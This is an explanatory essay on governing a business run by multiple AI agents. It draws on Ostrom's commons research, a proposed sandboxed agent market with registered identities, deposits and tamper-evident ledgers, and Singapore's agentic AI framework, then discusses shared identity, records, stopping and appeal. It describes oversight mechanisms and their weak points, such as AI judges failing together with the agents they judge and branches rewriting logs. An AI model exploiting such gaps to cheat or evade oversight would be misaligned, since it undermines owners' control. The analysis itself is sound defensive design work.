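The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied *polycentric governance*, in which many centres make decisions independently, often in overlapping areas, but take account of each other and follow some common rules. Such an arrangement is neither a pure market nor a hierarchy with a single top. In research on American police forces, she and her colleagues found that small departments often served residents at least as well as large ones. Large units had an advantage in services such as crime laboratories, so whether to centralize depended on the service.

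Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who shared a limited number of good fishing spots. Each September they drew lots for the spots, then moved one spot east every day until January and one spot west every day from then on, so that everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced this themselves, because anyone who cheated would turn up at someone else's spot for that day. They also left a list of the spots with the local authorities. The shop's branches could similarly rotate through the best hours at the loading bay, using a common list and with nobody assigning the hours.

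Ostrom drew several design principles from successes and failures of this kind. Among other things, the rules should make clear who may use a resource, users should have a say in changing the rules, penalties should start small, and disputes should be cheap to settle. Large systems should have several nested layers.

The owners can use these principles as a checklist, but the fishers' success is weak evidence that ten AI supervisors would cooperate, because the fishers depended on the fish for a living and had to face their neighbours every day. An AI supervisor such as the head of purchasing has no livelihood to lose, and the owners may replace it at any time.

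### A market inside a sandbox

Tomašev and colleagues combine distributed decisions with strong central governance. They worry that AI with general, human-level abilities may first emerge from a network of specialized agents, where nobody would immediately recognize it. They propose having agents trade with each other in a *sandbox*, an environment whose connections to the outside world people define, monitor and control.

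If the shop's branches belonged to different firms, they could trade in such a market. Before a storage agent could enter, a central directory would register its identity and link it to a legal owner. The agent would also register a role, which would determine what tools and data it could use. To accept a risky job, it would have to deposit money. A program would pay the agent once its work met the contract's terms, and an AI judge would assess the quality if the program couldn't. Every transaction would go into a ledger that nobody could secretly alter. If the agent cheated, the market could revoke its identity and freeze its deposit.

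No controller would tell the storage agent which jobs to take, but the agent would depend on the centre for its identity, its record and its permission to continue. The design thus follows Hayek's argument about decisions but gives the centre nearly everything on the list of premises for central governance.

The proposal has weaknesses besides the risk of capture. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for, but admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate beforehand. They also want people to verify whatever leaves the sandbox, but acknowledge that the volume could overwhelm the reviewers. The layers of defence also have to fail largely independently, and an AI judge that shared a model with the agents it judges would not fail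 independently of them. The paper reports no experiments, and many of its measures don't yet exist in finished form.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore published its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. In its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) stresses that humans are ultimately accountable. Version 1.5 followed in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

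The framework centralizes control more than the sandbox does within a company, but much less between companies. IMDA recommends that each organization issue and track all its agents' identities through one system, so that forgotten agents don't accumulate. For outside suppliers, it relies mainly on contracts and requests for information. It also warns that outcomes become harder to predict when agents cross organizational boundaries, but doesn't propose a common authority to deal with that.

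One of its case studies shows how a company can keep some decisions with people and leave others to agents. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of request to its internal IT help desk by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, which an engineer has to approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

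This is a practical version of the choice between one approval and two. A mistaken password reset is easy to correct, so a second approval would mostly cause delay, but a mistaken security change could do serious damage. The case study reports that Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it doesn't report how often the agent makes mistakes. Dayos also builds the platform the agent runs on, so the evidence is not independent.

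IMDA also recommends checking the people who approve agents' actions. If they take only seconds to decide or rarely overrule an agent, they may be approving requests without reading them. When nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

### What has to be common to all

People most often want to centralize identity, records, stopping and appeal. For each of these functions, the owners can ask which part fails if every branch handles it separately.

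*Identity* requires a unique name for every agent and a link to whoever is responsible for it, but one office needn't issue all the names. Countries share a list of telephone country codes, for example, and each assigns its own numbers. Each of the shop's branches could likewise issue names that begin with its own code, though all the branches would have to use the same format and share a list of cancelled names. Otherwise an agent that purchasing had removed for fraud could reappear in returns with a new name and a clean record.

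For *records*, the branches need a common format, a common clock and a rule against deleting anything. Most of the contents can stay at the branches, which also keeps customers' letters away from agents that don't need them. To guard against a branch rewriting its history, the owners could have it deposit a coded fingerprint of its log with an outsider every hour. The fingerprint would reveal a later change, but not an entry that was false from the start. Anything that several branches use, such as warehouse space, still needs a single ledger.

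Each supervisor should be able to halt its own agents, and the owners need a way to halt everything without the branches' cooperation. Giving each of the ten heads the power to halt everything would be a mistake. If each raised a false alarm on 1% of days, independently of the others, the shop would close on about 35 days a year. Requiring two heads to agree would reduce that to one or two days a year, but a real emergency would continue until a second head noticed it. A full stop can also do damage, for instance by delaying a replacement part for a customer's broken boiler, so the owners should decide beforehand which work continues.

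An *appeal* process needs a shared entry point, because a customer can't be expected to know which of ten branches refused a refund, let alone which agent. Hardly any of the documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined made clear how an affected person could object. IMDA asks organizations to name a human contact for users dissatisfied with a decision, but this helps only if that person can get the decision changed.

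Someone in the branch who didn't make the original decision can usually hear the complaint. Nobody at the centre will know better whether a chair arrived with a scratch. A common reviewer is necessary when two branches blame each other or when the case depends on what a common rule means. People who have never bought anything from the shop must also be able to complain. If the form requires an order number, neighbours woken by the shop's lorries at four in the morning can't use it.
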